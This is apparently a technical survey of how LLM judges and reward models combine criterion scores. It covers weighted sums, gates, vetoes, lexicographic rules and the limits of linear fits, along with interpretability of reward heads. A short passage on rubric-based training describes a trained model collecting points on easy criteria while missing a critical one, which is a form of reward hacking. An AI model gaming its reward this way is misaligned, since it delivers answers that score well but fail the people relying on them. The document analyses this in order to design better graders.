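# Gating and threshold effects in the scores of LLM judges and reward models

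## Judge scores, weighted sums and gates

LLM judges and reward models both grade text. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a response or to choose the better of two. A reward model is trained to output a single number for a response, representing how much people would prefer it. Developers use both to compare models, filter data and pick which of several drafts a user sees. They also use them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

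Researchers who want to know what a grader rewards usually split quality into criteria, such as correctness, safety and style, and model the overall score as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. This assumes that enough style can always make up for missing correctness. Schoolteachers often don't mark that way, and may keep the total low for a wrong answer however well it is written. Researchers can test whether LLM judges and reward models do the same and, if so, how poorly a weighted sum describes their scores.

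### Where the scores come from

Judges work in two main formats, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment and pairwise comparison. In direct assessment, the judge reads one response and gives it an absolute score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the score is a whole number from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, without instructions for combining them. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one.

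A pairwise verdict carries less information than criterion scores. Suppose one criterion asks for the right final answer and another for supporting reasoning. Criterion scores record which of the two a response met, but "A is better" does not. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can work out the verdict from the criterion scores, but not the reverse.

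Reward models mostly learn from pairwise verdicts all the same. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which, as *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes it, explains the outcome of each comparison by the relative hidden scores of the two items. Writing $r$ for the hidden score,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

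Training adjusts the model so that its score differences fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only these differences, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of zero does not mean "fail".

Scoring by criterion requires a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what counts as meeting each one. The evaluation framework *Autorubric* (2026) has the judge score each criterion in a separate call. This limits halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for the others. Many rubrics allow only a yes or a no for each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also allows half credit on criteria that a judge has to assess.

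Rubric researchers call it explicit aggregation when a formula computes the overall score from the criterion scores, and implicit aggregation when the judge reads the whole rubric and outputs a single number, as in *Judging the Judges* (2026). With explicit aggregation, anyone can look up the scoring rule. Researchers have to infer a formula from the scores when aggregation is implicit, when the judge has no rubric, or when the scores come from a reward model.

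### The weighted sum and what a weight means

Let $x_k(y)$ be the score of response $y$ on criterion $k$. The weighted sum is

$$S(y) = b + \sum_k w_k\, x_k(y),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $b$ a constant. Rubric designers commonly set $b$ to zero and divide by the total of the positive weights, so that full marks come to 1; bad behaviours get negative weights. An additive model is the wider family. It replaces each $w_k x_k$ with any curve $f_k(x_k)$, and it may pass the total through a link function, a curve that turns the sum into the predicted score or probability. The $\sigma$ above is one.

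For pairwise choices, put the weighted sum in place of $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. The constants cancel and only differences between the two responses remain:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(b' + \sum_k w_k\, d_k\Big), \qquad d_k = x_k(A) - x_k(B).$$

The new constant $b'$ allows for a judge that favours whichever response comes first. If the judge only reports which response is better on each criterion, $d_k$ can be $+1$ for A, $-1$ for B and $0$ for a tie. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a model of this form and warn that its weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

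In this form, a weight acts on the odds. With a weight of 0.7 on clarity, moving from a tie on clarity to a win for A multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2, whatever the scores on the other criteria. The change in probability depends on the starting probability, because the link function flattens towards its ends. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 95% chance only to 97%.

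The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between criteria, though people tend to read them as measures of importance. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show why a weighted sum cannot support that reading. They discuss indices that rank countries, but the argument applies to any weighted sum. If the score on criterion $j$ drops by one point, criterion $r$ must rise by $w_j / w_r$ points to restore the total, and this ratio is the same at every level of both criteria.

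The exchange rate between two criteria depends on their units. If correctness and style both run from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, one point of correctness offsets three points of style. If correctness is recorded from 0 to 1 instead, its weight must be 6 to keep the grader the same. Normalising the scores doesn't remove this dependence, as Munda and Nardo show with the incomes of several countries. If an analyst divides each correctness score by the highest in the batch, the same grader has a correctness weight of 6 when the highest score is 10 and 3 when it is 5.

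*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly tell met from unmet criteria but score them further apart on some criteria than on others. If it gives 0.9 for met and 0.1 for unmet on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, then under equal weights, meeting the first raises the total four times as much as meeting the second.

### Compensatory rules, gates, thresholds and priorities

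A scoring rule is compensatory when a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. For example, a history answer that gives the wrong year for a treaty can earn the lost points back through clear prose and good structure. Every weighted sum with positive weights is compensatory, at least until the other criteria reach the top of their scales.

A gate is a rule by which failing one criterion caps the overall score or stops the other criteria from counting. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, give a good example of where one is useful. Asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup, a response states that Qatar was the host, that its capital is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The response reads fluently and its last step follows validly, but the answer is wrong. One of their scoring rules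 takes a weighted average of seven scores for each reasoning step, but only if logical validity and factual grounding both reach 0.5. Otherwise the step gets the lower of those two scores, and the other five don't count.

A veto is the most severe kind of gate, in which a single failure sets the score to zero or disqualifies the response. Under a veto, medical advice that recommends a dangerous dose gets no credit, even if it is complete and kindly worded. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by a series of checks, each worth 1 or 0, so a single 0 makes the whole reward zero.

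Threshold effects are jumps or changes of slope in the overall score when a criterion passes a certain level. A grader might treat an essay with no sources and an essay with two alike, then add two points for a third source. Threshold effects are easy to confuse with gates, and the two often occur together. In Zhang and colleagues' rule, for example, the overall score of a step with 0.9 on everything except grounding jumps from 0.49 to 0.82 as grounding rises from 0.49 to 0.50. But for the essay grader, good style is worth as much at two sources as at three, so an additive model with a stepped curve for sources describes that grader exactly.

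Thresholds can also apply to the gap between two responses' scores. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) reviews a family of decision methods that use two such thresholds for each criterion. The indifference threshold is the largest gap that still counts as no difference, and the preference threshold is the gap at which a clear preference begins. Gaps between the two fall in a zone of hesitation. Two answers that score 8.0 and 8.2 for clarity might count as equally clear.

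A lexicographic rule compares responses on the most important criterion first and uses the next only to break ties. When correctness ranks above style, a clumsy right answer to an algebra problem beats an elegant wrong one, and the more elegant answer wins if both are right.

### Large weight, first place and off switch

"Correctness dominates" can mean that correctness has a very large weight, that the grader compares it before anything else, or that failing it makes the other criteria stop counting (a gate). Calling a criterion "essential" could mean any of the three. Many pairs of answers don't show which is meant, because a correct answer in decent prose beats an incorrect one in all three cases. The table lists some pairs that distinguish the three meanings. Correctness and style are scored from 0 to 10, and the gate sets the overall score to the lowest value on the scale when correctness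 is below 5.

| Pair of answers | Very large weight on correctness | Correctness compared first | Gate on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both score 2 for correctness; B has better style | B ahead, by the same margin as if both were right | B ahead, since style breaks the tie | No difference |
| A scores 9 and B scores 8 for correctness; B has much better style | Depends on the weights | A ahead | Depends on the weights |
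| A scores 9 and B scores 2 for correctness; B has much better style | A ahead, unless the style gap outweighs seven points of correctness | A ahead | A ahead |

The first row distinguishes a gate from the other two rules. Among wrong answers, style keeps its full effect under a large weight, decides the ranking under a lexicographic rule and has no effect under the gate. The second row distinguishes the lexicographic rule, under which a one-point lead in correctness decides the ranking even though both answers would pass the gate. A softer gate, such as one that caps the score at 3, would still let style affect scores below the cap, so a small effect of style among wrong answers does not rule out a gate.

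Rubric designers mix up gates and weights. The instructions for writing criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential criterion as a critical fact or safety check whose omission "invalidates the response", which implies a veto. Under the same instructions, the criterion also gets a numerical weight, and if the reward is a weighted sum, omitting the critical fact lowers the reward only by that weight.

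Yu and colleagues wrote their rule with this problem in mind. They compute the weighted sum, then set it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. Additional criteria refine the score of a response that has passed. A rule can also give one criterion priority without cancelling the others. Zhang and colleagues' second rule, which chooses among finished answers, ranks candidates that passed an evidence check above those that did not, and uses the judge's preference only to order candidates within each group.

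### What depends on the summary

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a grader would ever pass an unsafe answer, and the fitted weights are 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for style, on equal scales. Read literally, these weights mean that five points of style make up for one point of safety, so a polished enough answer can pass despite being somewhat unsafe. If the grader actually applies a veto, this is a false alarm. The opposite mistake seems worse to me, as it would to anyone who has to approve a medical chatbot. The auditor sees the large safety weight, assumes that safety is a gate, and never checks whether a polished but unsafe answer can pass.

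Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, argue for writing a rubric's logic as a program that an auditor can read and run. They argue that a flat checklist treats each criterion as contributing independently and linearly, while real evaluation involves prerequisites, alternatives, penalties and overrides. In their example, a patient's mention of a penicillin allergy should activate a separate branch of the rubric, which rewards other antibiotics and penalises a recommendation of amoxicillin without a caveat. A single weight for "recommends a suitable antibiotic" cannot make the score depend on the allergy in this way.

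The scoring rule matters more in training, because the model adapts to whatever the rule rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the incentive that a weighted sum creates. Meeting a criterion adds its share of the total weight to the score, however hard the criterion is to meet. If a correct decision about urgent care and a reminder to drink water have equal weight, they add the same amount, even though the reminder is far easier to produce. A model can therefore miss the decision and make up the points on other criteria.

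The paper's remedy is to group criteria and reward a group only when all of its criteria are met. Suppose three equally weighted criteria carry 0.3 of the total weight together, and the model meets each independently of the others. Scored separately, each adds 0.1 to the expected reward as the chance of meeting it goes from 0 to 1. Scored as a group, each adds 0.3 times the chance that the other two are met, which is 0.012 if the model meets each of the others a fifth of the time and 0.243 if it meets each of them nine times in ten. Grouping therefore removes most of the value of meeting an easy criterion in isolation and raises the value of meeting the last one a group lacks. The group scores are still summed, so success in one group can make up for failure in another.

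Gates also have a drawback in training. Several of these projects use group relative policy optimisation, a method that samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If every answer in the group fails a veto, every reward is zero and none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt about which answer came closest to passing.

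## Which scoring rules a weighted sum can reproduce

A grader with two yes-or-no criteria, correctness and style, might give every wrong answer a 2, whether plain or polished, a plain right answer a 6, and a polished right answer a 10. Correctness is then a gate, because polish adds four points to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one. A weighted sum gives style the same weight in both cases, so it can't match all four scores. The size of the mismatch, and the chance that a researcher notices it, depend on which answers are in the sample.

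### Fitting the capped score

Start with equal numbers of the four kinds of answer. Right answers average 8 and wrong ones 2, so least squares, which makes the squared errors as small as possible, gives correctness a weight of 6. Polished answers average 6 and plain ones 4, so style gets a weight of 2. The overall average is 5, which fixes the constant at 1:

$$S = 1 + 6 \times \text{correct} + 2 \times \text{polished}.$$

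Every prediction is off by one point, so the mean squared error is 1. The scores have a variance of $(3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 5^2)/4 = 11$. R², the share of that variance that the model accounts for, is $1 - 1/11 = 0.91$. For a polished wrong answer, the model predicts 3 instead of 2.

Now suppose only 1% of the answers are wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are polished. Right answers still average six points more than wrong ones, so the correctness weight stays at 6. The style weight is the average number of points polish adds across the sample, $0.99 \times 4 + 0.01 \times 0 = 3.96$. The mean score is 7.94, so the constant is $7.94 - 0.99 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 3.96 = 0.02$.

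| | Grader's score | Fit, half the answers wrong | Fit, 1% wrong | Fit, no plain wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | −2 (not in sample) |
| Wrong, polished | 2 | 3 | 3.98 | 2 |
| Right, plain | 6 | 7 | 6.02 | 6 |
| Right, polished | 10 | 9 | 9.98 | 10 |
| Correctness weight | | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Style weight | | 2 | 3.96 | 4 |
| R² | | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |

When 1% of the answers are wrong, the mean squared error is $0.01 \times 1.98^2 + 0.99 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0396$ and the variance of the scores is 4.32, so R² rises to 0.99. But the error on each wrong answer nearly doubles, from 1 point to 1.98. Wrong answers are 1% of the sample but account for 99% of the remaining squared error. Polish adds nothing to a wrong answer's score, but a researcher who reads the fitted weights literally will conclude that it adds almost four points.

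For any share $q$ of wrong answers, with half of each group polished, the same arithmetic gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{q}{1 + 9q},$$

which stays above 0.90 however common wrong answers are. So a high R² is no evidence against a gate. In this example it is guaranteed.

The last column of the table shows a worse case, in which all the wrong answers come from a fluent model and none is plain. Three kinds of answer remain, and a weighted sum with a constant and two weights can fit any three scores for them perfectly. The gate can't be detected from these data, because detecting it requires comparing plain and polished wrong answers.

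The same grader's style weight ranges from 2 to 4 across the three samples, and its correctness weight from 6 to 8. Two researchers who audit one judge on different data could therefore report different weights even if both ran the regression correctly. Researchers also don't reliably check whether a linear model is appropriate. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a survey by Jones and colleagues in which only 15 of the 83 papers that needed to check this did so directly.

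### Weights that encode an order of priority

A weighted sum can exactly reproduce a lexicographic rule over yes-or-no criteria, even though such a rule never lets a lower criterion make up for a lost point on a higher one. Suppose a grader compares responses on safety first, then correctness, then style, and these criteria have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A response that is safe but wrong and plain totals 4, so it beats one that is unsafe but correct and polished, which totals 3. The eight possible combinations get the totals 0 to 7 in the same order as the lexicographic ranking, because each total is a three-digit binary number whose digits are the scores for safety, correctness and style.

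The trick works because each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, credit this condition to Martignon and Hoffrage and extend it to criteria with more than two levels. Number the criteria from most to least important. Write $\delta_k$ for the smallest gap between neighbouring levels of criterion $k$ and $R_k$ for the distance from its bottom level to its top. A weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic order if and only if

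$$w_k\,\delta_k > \sum_{j > k} w_j R_j \quad \text{for every criterion } k \text{ but the last.}$$

The smallest possible step on one criterion must add more to the sum than the largest possible contribution from all lower-priority criteria combined. With three criteria scored in whole points from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 work. If the judge can give tenths of a point, the steps are smaller, so the weights must be larger, such as 10,201, 101 and 1.

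No weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic rule on a continuous scale, because however much weight correctness gets, a large lead in style can overturn a small enough lead in correctness. No numerical score of any form can represent a lexicographic rule over two or more continuous criteria, a result that Kohli and Jedidi trace to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. If such a score existed, the scores at each level of correctness would span an interval, from the plainest answer to the most polished. Intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, because the more correct answer always scores higher. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

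Neither a weighted sum nor a reward model that outputs a single number can follow a lexicographic rule over truly continuous criteria, and it is hard to see why anyone would want one to. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that refusing all trade-offs is unreasonable mainly at the margin, where a tiny lead on one attribute overrides a large deficit on another. The rule makes sense when the options never differ by so little. For example, putting correctness before polish is sensible if correctness means that the final answer is right, but strange if it means that a correctness score of 0.83 beats 0.82 however polished the other answer is.

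People seem to avoid the problem by using coarser criteria. When Kohli and Jedidi analysed how consumers ranked notebook computers, two-thirds of the subjects followed some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five followed the standard kind. Some treated several levels of an attribute as equal. One buyer, for example, cared whether a computer was branded but not whether it was a Dell or a Compaq. Others split an attribute. One put Dell above everything, then compared prices, and only then preferred Compaq to an unknown maker. An additive model can represent these variants too if each level has its own value. The rule may also leave out some criteria. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (Wilson and George, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who compares flights by airline and then by time of day, and is indifferent between economy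 and business class. A weighted sum can represent this by giving cabin class a weight of zero.

The weights in such a model can't be read as exchange rates. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 100, 10 and 1, so it would be meaningless to say that safety matters twice as much as correctness. Kohli and Jedidi warn against this reading. They also warn against using least squares to recover a lexicographic rule, because least squares assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. When they ran LINMAP, a standard method for estimating weights from preference orderings, on simulated lexicographic preferences with some errors mixed in, it gave a weight of zero to every attribute but one in most cases. An auditor who saw that output might conclude that the respondent cared only about that attribute.

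A weighted sum can reproduce a priority without reproducing a gate. The capped grader gives plain and polished wrong answers the same score. A weighted sum can do that only if its style weight is zero, which would also give plain and polished right answers the same score.

### What a link function can repair

A curve placed on top of the sum is enough to fix this. Take the weights from the last column of the table and replace any total below 2 with 2:

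$$\text{score} = \max(2,\; -2 + 8 \times \text{correct} + 4 \times \text{polished}).$$

The sums are −2, 2, 6 and 10, and the link function turns them into 2, 2, 6 and 10, the same scores the grader gives. Polish adds four points to every answer's sum, but it doesn't raise a wrong answer's score because the link function is flat between −2 and 2.

The same device reproduces harsher rules, such as the veto in *CARE*. If the rubric score is a weighted sum between 0 and 1, one can subtract 1 for each failed check and replace negative totals with 0. This form even covers a grader that reports only its lowest criterion score. For example, if two criteria run from 1 to 3, one can give the three levels the values 0, 3 and 4. If either criterion is at 1, the total is at most 4. If the lower one is at 2, the total is 6 or 7, and if both are at 3, it is 8. A stepped link function then converts these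 totals back to 1, 2 and 3.

The additive family is much wider than the weighted sum, and some additive models can represent gates, but the plain weighted sums that most people fit can't. Kitch and Shah simulated noisy scores from a lowest-criterion rule and found that the error of linear regression stopped falling at around 400 samples. More data made the estimates of the weights more precise, but a linear model still couldn't match the shape of the rule.

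With pairwise data, the flat stretch has to be applied to each response's sum separately, but the logistic model uses only differences between criterion scores. If a polished answer and a plain one are both right or both wrong, the correctness difference is 0 and the style difference is 1, so the logistic model must give both kinds of pair the same probability. But if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the capped scores, the polished answer wins $\sigma(10 - 6) = 98\%$ of the time among right answers and $\sigma(2 - 2) = 50\%$ among wrong ones. The logistic model's best-fitting probability is 74% if the two kinds of pair are equally common, and 97.7% if only one pair in a hundred consists of wrong answers.

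Replacing $\sigma$ with another curve would not help, because the inputs are identical. The analyst has to add the two answers' shared level of correctness as an input, or score each response before taking the difference. A data set that records only "A is better on style, tie on correctness" lacks the information needed to do either.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

When the effect of polish depends on correctness, the two criteria interact. Some interactions exist only on one scale. Suppose polish raises a wrong answer from 2 to 3 and a right answer from 6 to 9. It adds three times as many points to the right answer, but it adds $\log 1.5$ to the logarithm of both scores, so an additive model fits the log scores perfectly.

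Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychologists who measured the probability of a response but wanted to draw conclusions about something unobserved, such as the strength of a memory. Many of their interactions meant little unless they specified how the two were related. A researcher who uses a judge's scores from 1 to 10 to study how the judge weighs quality internally faces a similar problem. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisited the argument with examples from research on forgetting and ageing. They call an interaction removable if a change of scale can make it vanish.

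A change of scale can also create interactions. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that, given enough data, any non-linear rescaling of an additive trait produces interactions, which in that paper are cases where a gene's effect depends on the environment. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales among the cases where this happens, and LLM judges commonly give both kinds of score.

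The capped score is a borderline case. No transformation of the recorded scores can separate the two wrong answers, since both are 2. The link function above works only because it maps the sum to the score, and so can give different sums the same score. If polish added even a tenth of a point to a wrong answer, the scores would be 2, 2.1, 6 and 10, and a strictly increasing function could map them to −2, 2, 6 and 10, removing the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues add a category for interactions on the border between removable and non-removable.

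Whether it matters that a link function can remove an interaction depends on how the scores are used. If a developer only uses them to pick the best of several drafts, a strictly increasing link function doesn't change the choice, and an additive model that gets the order right is good enough. If the scores are training rewards or are compared with a pass mark, their actual values matter. In those cases, a grader that gives a wrong answer only a tenth of a point for polish almost has a gate, even if a link function could remove the interaction.

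If a feature raises some scores and lowers others, no change of scale can remove that reversal. For example, a grader might lower a wrong answer's score from 3 to 1 for polish, perhaps because confident errors mislead more people, but raise a right answer's score from 6 to 10. In an additive model, polish moves the sum in the same direction for every answer, and a non-decreasing link function can't turn a rise into a drop. The genetics paper gives the same kind of example, in which a gene variant raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another.

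Some scoring rules have no reversals, yet no monotone transformation can turn them into a weighted sum. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* claims that if the lines on an interaction plot don't cross, some monotone transformation will remove the interaction. That is true when each criterion has two levels and improving either one always raises the score, but it fails with three levels, as a counterexample from Kitch and Shah shows.

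### How bad the mismatch can get

Kitch and Shah assume only that raising a criterion score never lowers the overall score, which rules out reversals. They ask how badly the usual models can fail under this assumption when there are $d$ criteria, each with $m$ levels, and overall scores lie between 0 and 1. Their argument starts from a table like the one below, where their scores are multiplied by ten and their two unnamed criteria are labeled correctness and style.

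| | Weak style | Fair style | Strong style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak correctness | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Fair correctness | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Strong correctness | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Scores rise along every row and down every column, so no lines cross, but no additive model with a rising link function can produce this order. Suppose one could, and let $p$ be the sum's gain when correctness goes from weak to fair, and $q$ its gain from fair to strong. At fair style, the first improvement raises the score from 2 to 5. At weak style, the second raises it from 3 to 4, which lies inside that range, so $p > q$. But at fair style the second improvement raises the score from 5 to 8, and at strong style the first raises it from 6 to 7, which lies inside that range, so $q > p$. The two inequalities contradict each other.

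Proposition 4.2 turns this table into a result about ranking. For at least two criteria with at least three levels each, there is a monotone scoring rule for which every additive model, with any rising curves and any rising link function, misranks at least a fixed share of all pairs. A tie in the model counts as half an error if the true scores differ. The proof covers the whole grid with copies of the small table. Errors inside the copies become a vanishing share of all pairs as the grid grows, so Kitch and Shah add tiny, distinct amounts to the cells, which also forces at least one error between any two copies.

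Proposition 4.1 adds interactions to the model, which may now include the product of any set of criteria, each passed through its own rising curve, with a rising link function on top. If there are at least two criteria with at least four levels each, and all combinations of levels are equally likely, there is still a monotone rule that no such model can fit with a mean squared error below a fixed positive bound. The proof uses a four-by-four table in which, as before, two inequalities require a ratio of gains to be above a certain value and two others require it to be below that value. The products are restricted because each criterion keeps the same curve in all of them, whereas a model with a free parameter for every combination of levels could fit any table.

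Kitch and Shah describe these errors as comparable to random guessing up to a constant factor, but the factor is large. When the number of levels is a multiple of four, their proof for two criteria shows that the worst-case mean squared error is at least 1/4,608, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Always predicting the middle of the scale gives a mean squared error of at most 1/4. For rankings, with a multiple of three levels, the lower bound is about one misranked pair in 81, while a random order would misrank half. The true worst case may be considerably worse, but the proofs don't establish that it is.

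Proposition 4.3, the most practical of the three, concerns two yes-or-no criteria and a weighted sum with no constant term, fitted by least squares to noise-free scores. The weights can rank the criteria in the wrong order, and they can differ even when the grader treats both criteria identically. As an example of the wrong order, suppose a response scores 1 if it meets both criteria, 0.25 if it meets only the first, and 0 otherwise. If no response in the sample meets only the second criterion, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 fit the scores perfectly. The second criterion then has three times the weight of the first, although a response that meets only the second would score 0.

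A weighted sum can give two criteria unequal weights even when the scoring rule treats them equally. Under a mutual gate, a response scores 1 if it meets both criteria and 0 otherwise, so failing either one stops the other from counting. Suppose 20 responses meet both criteria, 30 meet only the first and 10 meet only the second. Fitted without a constant, the weights are 0.18 for the first criterion and 0.55 for the second. Their ratio is exactly 1 to 3, the reverse of the ratio between 30 and 10, because each response that meets only one criterion scores zero and lowers that criterion's weight. The weights are still unequal, at 0.36 and 0.64, if the fit includes a constant and 20 further responses that meet neither criterion.

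Kitch and Shah apply the point to a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues, in which evaluators with expertise in only one of two relevant fields appeared to weight novelty more heavily than evaluators with expertise in both. If the true scoring rule has interactions and the two groups saw different mixes of proposals, the evaluators with expertise in both fields could actually be the ones who weight novelty more heavily. A comparison of two LLM judges could be misleading in the same way.

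All three propositions show that bad cases exist, but not that any real judge is one or that bad cases are common among monotone rules. The rule in the three-by-three table is odd. Going from fair to strong correctness adds one point with weak style, three with fair style and two with strong style, and it isn't obvious why a grader would score that way. A plain gate is much simpler, and the models in Propositions 4.1 and 4.2 can represent it exactly. Finding out what happens in typical cases requires data, such as the reviews that Kitch and Shah also analyse. The failure in Proposition 4.3 requires the least, only an interaction and an uneven sample, and both are easy to find.

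### Reward models with a linear last layer

Many reward models literally end in a weighted sum. The model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state $h$, and the last layer, or reward head, computes

$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a set of analysis tools around this formula. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models Nadaf tests, $h$ has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its output to a running total that becomes $h$, so the reward also splits exactly into one contribution per component.

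It doesn't follow that reward models are compensatory. The head adds up hidden features, and no rule says that these are correctness and style. Suppose that one feature is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that another is

$$z = \max(0,\; \text{correct} + \text{polished} - 1),$$

which is 1 only if the answer is both correct and polished. Neural networks compute functions of this kind all the time, by adding inputs and setting negative totals to zero. Now let the reward be $2 + 4 \times \text{correct} + 4z$. The four answers get 2, 2, 6 and 10. The reward is a weighted sum of its features and a gate in terms of the named criteria. The gate sits in the layers that compute $z$, and no inspection of the two weights would find it.

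Researchers use sparse autoencoders to identify the hidden features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes the feature activations by taking weighted sums of the hidden state and setting negative results to zero. The decoder then approximately rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of the features. Because the reward head is linear, applying it to each term of that sum gives each feature's approximate contribution to the reward.

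Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. They train the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward as $\sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. For a model with 4,096 hidden entries, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, and the encoder keeps the 192 strongest and sets the rest to zero. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Their 4-billion-parameter version scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response, while a Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters scores 71.8.

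GPT-4o then labels the features by reading passages that activate them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of $+8.01 \times 10^{-4}$, one for ethical considerations $+7.06 \times 10^{-4}$, and one for harmful actions and advice $-8.77 \times 10^{-4}$. If the calculation feature stays just as active when harmful advice appears, an answer could offset a unit of harmful advice with 1.1 units of calculation, which would be alarming. If harmful content instead suppresses the calculation feature, or pushes it out of the strongest 192, the model has something like a gate, with exactly the same weights.

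Feature labels can also mislead. In the sample with 1% wrong answers, the feature $z$ is active on nearly every polished answer, so a reader of the passages that activate it would probably label it "polish". The model would then appear to reward polish with a fixed weight of 4. Only the polished wrong answers, half a percent of the sample, would show that the label is incorrect. Real labels are also rough. One of the passages that Zhang, Shi and colleagues print for the ethics feature is a stock invitation to ask further questions.

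Zhang, Shi and colleagues also steer the reward by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards for safe responses to safety prompts rise, while other rewards barely move. This confirms that the feature contributes where it is active. It doesn't test whether safety changes what other features contribute, because changing a weight in the final sum leaves every activation as it was. *SteerRM* (2026) intervenes on the features themselves. It uses pairs of responses that differ in format to find the features that respond to the difference, then suppresses those features while an existing reward model runs. Doing this separately for right and wrong answers would directly test for a gate on correctness. If the gate exists, suppressing the format features should change only the scores of the right answers.

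Nadaf's results give another reason to intervene on components rather than rely on their contributions. For one pair of responses in each of three categories, Nadaf compared each component's contribution to the reward with the effect of swapping in that component's activity from the other response. The two rankings would agree if contributions predicted effects, but their average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for the second model, ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the final layer's main component contributed the most, 5.6 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping its counterpart in the first layer changed the reward by 30 points. Six pair-and-model combinations are very few, but the explanation is general. Later layers transform the output of earlier ones, and a component's term in the final sum leaves out the effects it has through those later layers.

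When Nadaf added a direction for "agreement" or "verbosity" to Skywork's hidden state in growing amounts, the reward rose in a straight line. For all six concepts tested, the slope is close to 2.9 times the concept's alignment with $w$, as one would expect if the direction was added just before the reward head, where a straight line is guaranteed. In that case, the result would be weak support for a compensatory reading, because it would show little about how the earlier layers combine verbosity with correctness.

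ArmoRM has 19 separate objectives and a component that sets their weights according to the prompt. Engineers call this component a gating network, although it need not contain a gate in the sense used here. For any single prompt, the final step can be a weighted sum of the 19 objective scores. The weights change across prompts, so a regression that pools many prompts estimates an average of them, much as the style weight of 3.96 averaged the value of polish over right and wrong answers.

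## Regressions of overall scores on criterion scores

Psychologists were fitting weighted sums to human judgements long before LLM judges existed. Much of this work grew out of Egon Brunswik's lens model of the 1950s, in which a person perceives the world through a set of imperfect cues. A researcher would give a clinician or an admissions officer many cases, each described by the same cues, and regress the expert's ratings on the cues. Researchers now study LLM judges in the same way, by regressing the overall scores of answers on their criterion scores.

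The experts often described rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as requiring every cue to be adequate. Hillel Einhorn (1970), in *The Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making*, approximated this rule by a product of powers,

$$y = \prod_k x_k^{w_k},$$

which falls towards zero when any one cue does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ordinary regression can fit it. Lewis Goldberg (1971), in *Five Models of Clinical Judgment*, compared this formula and three other non-linear ones with a weighted sum, using the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had read 861 personality-test profiles. For most of the psychologists, the weighted sum fitted best.

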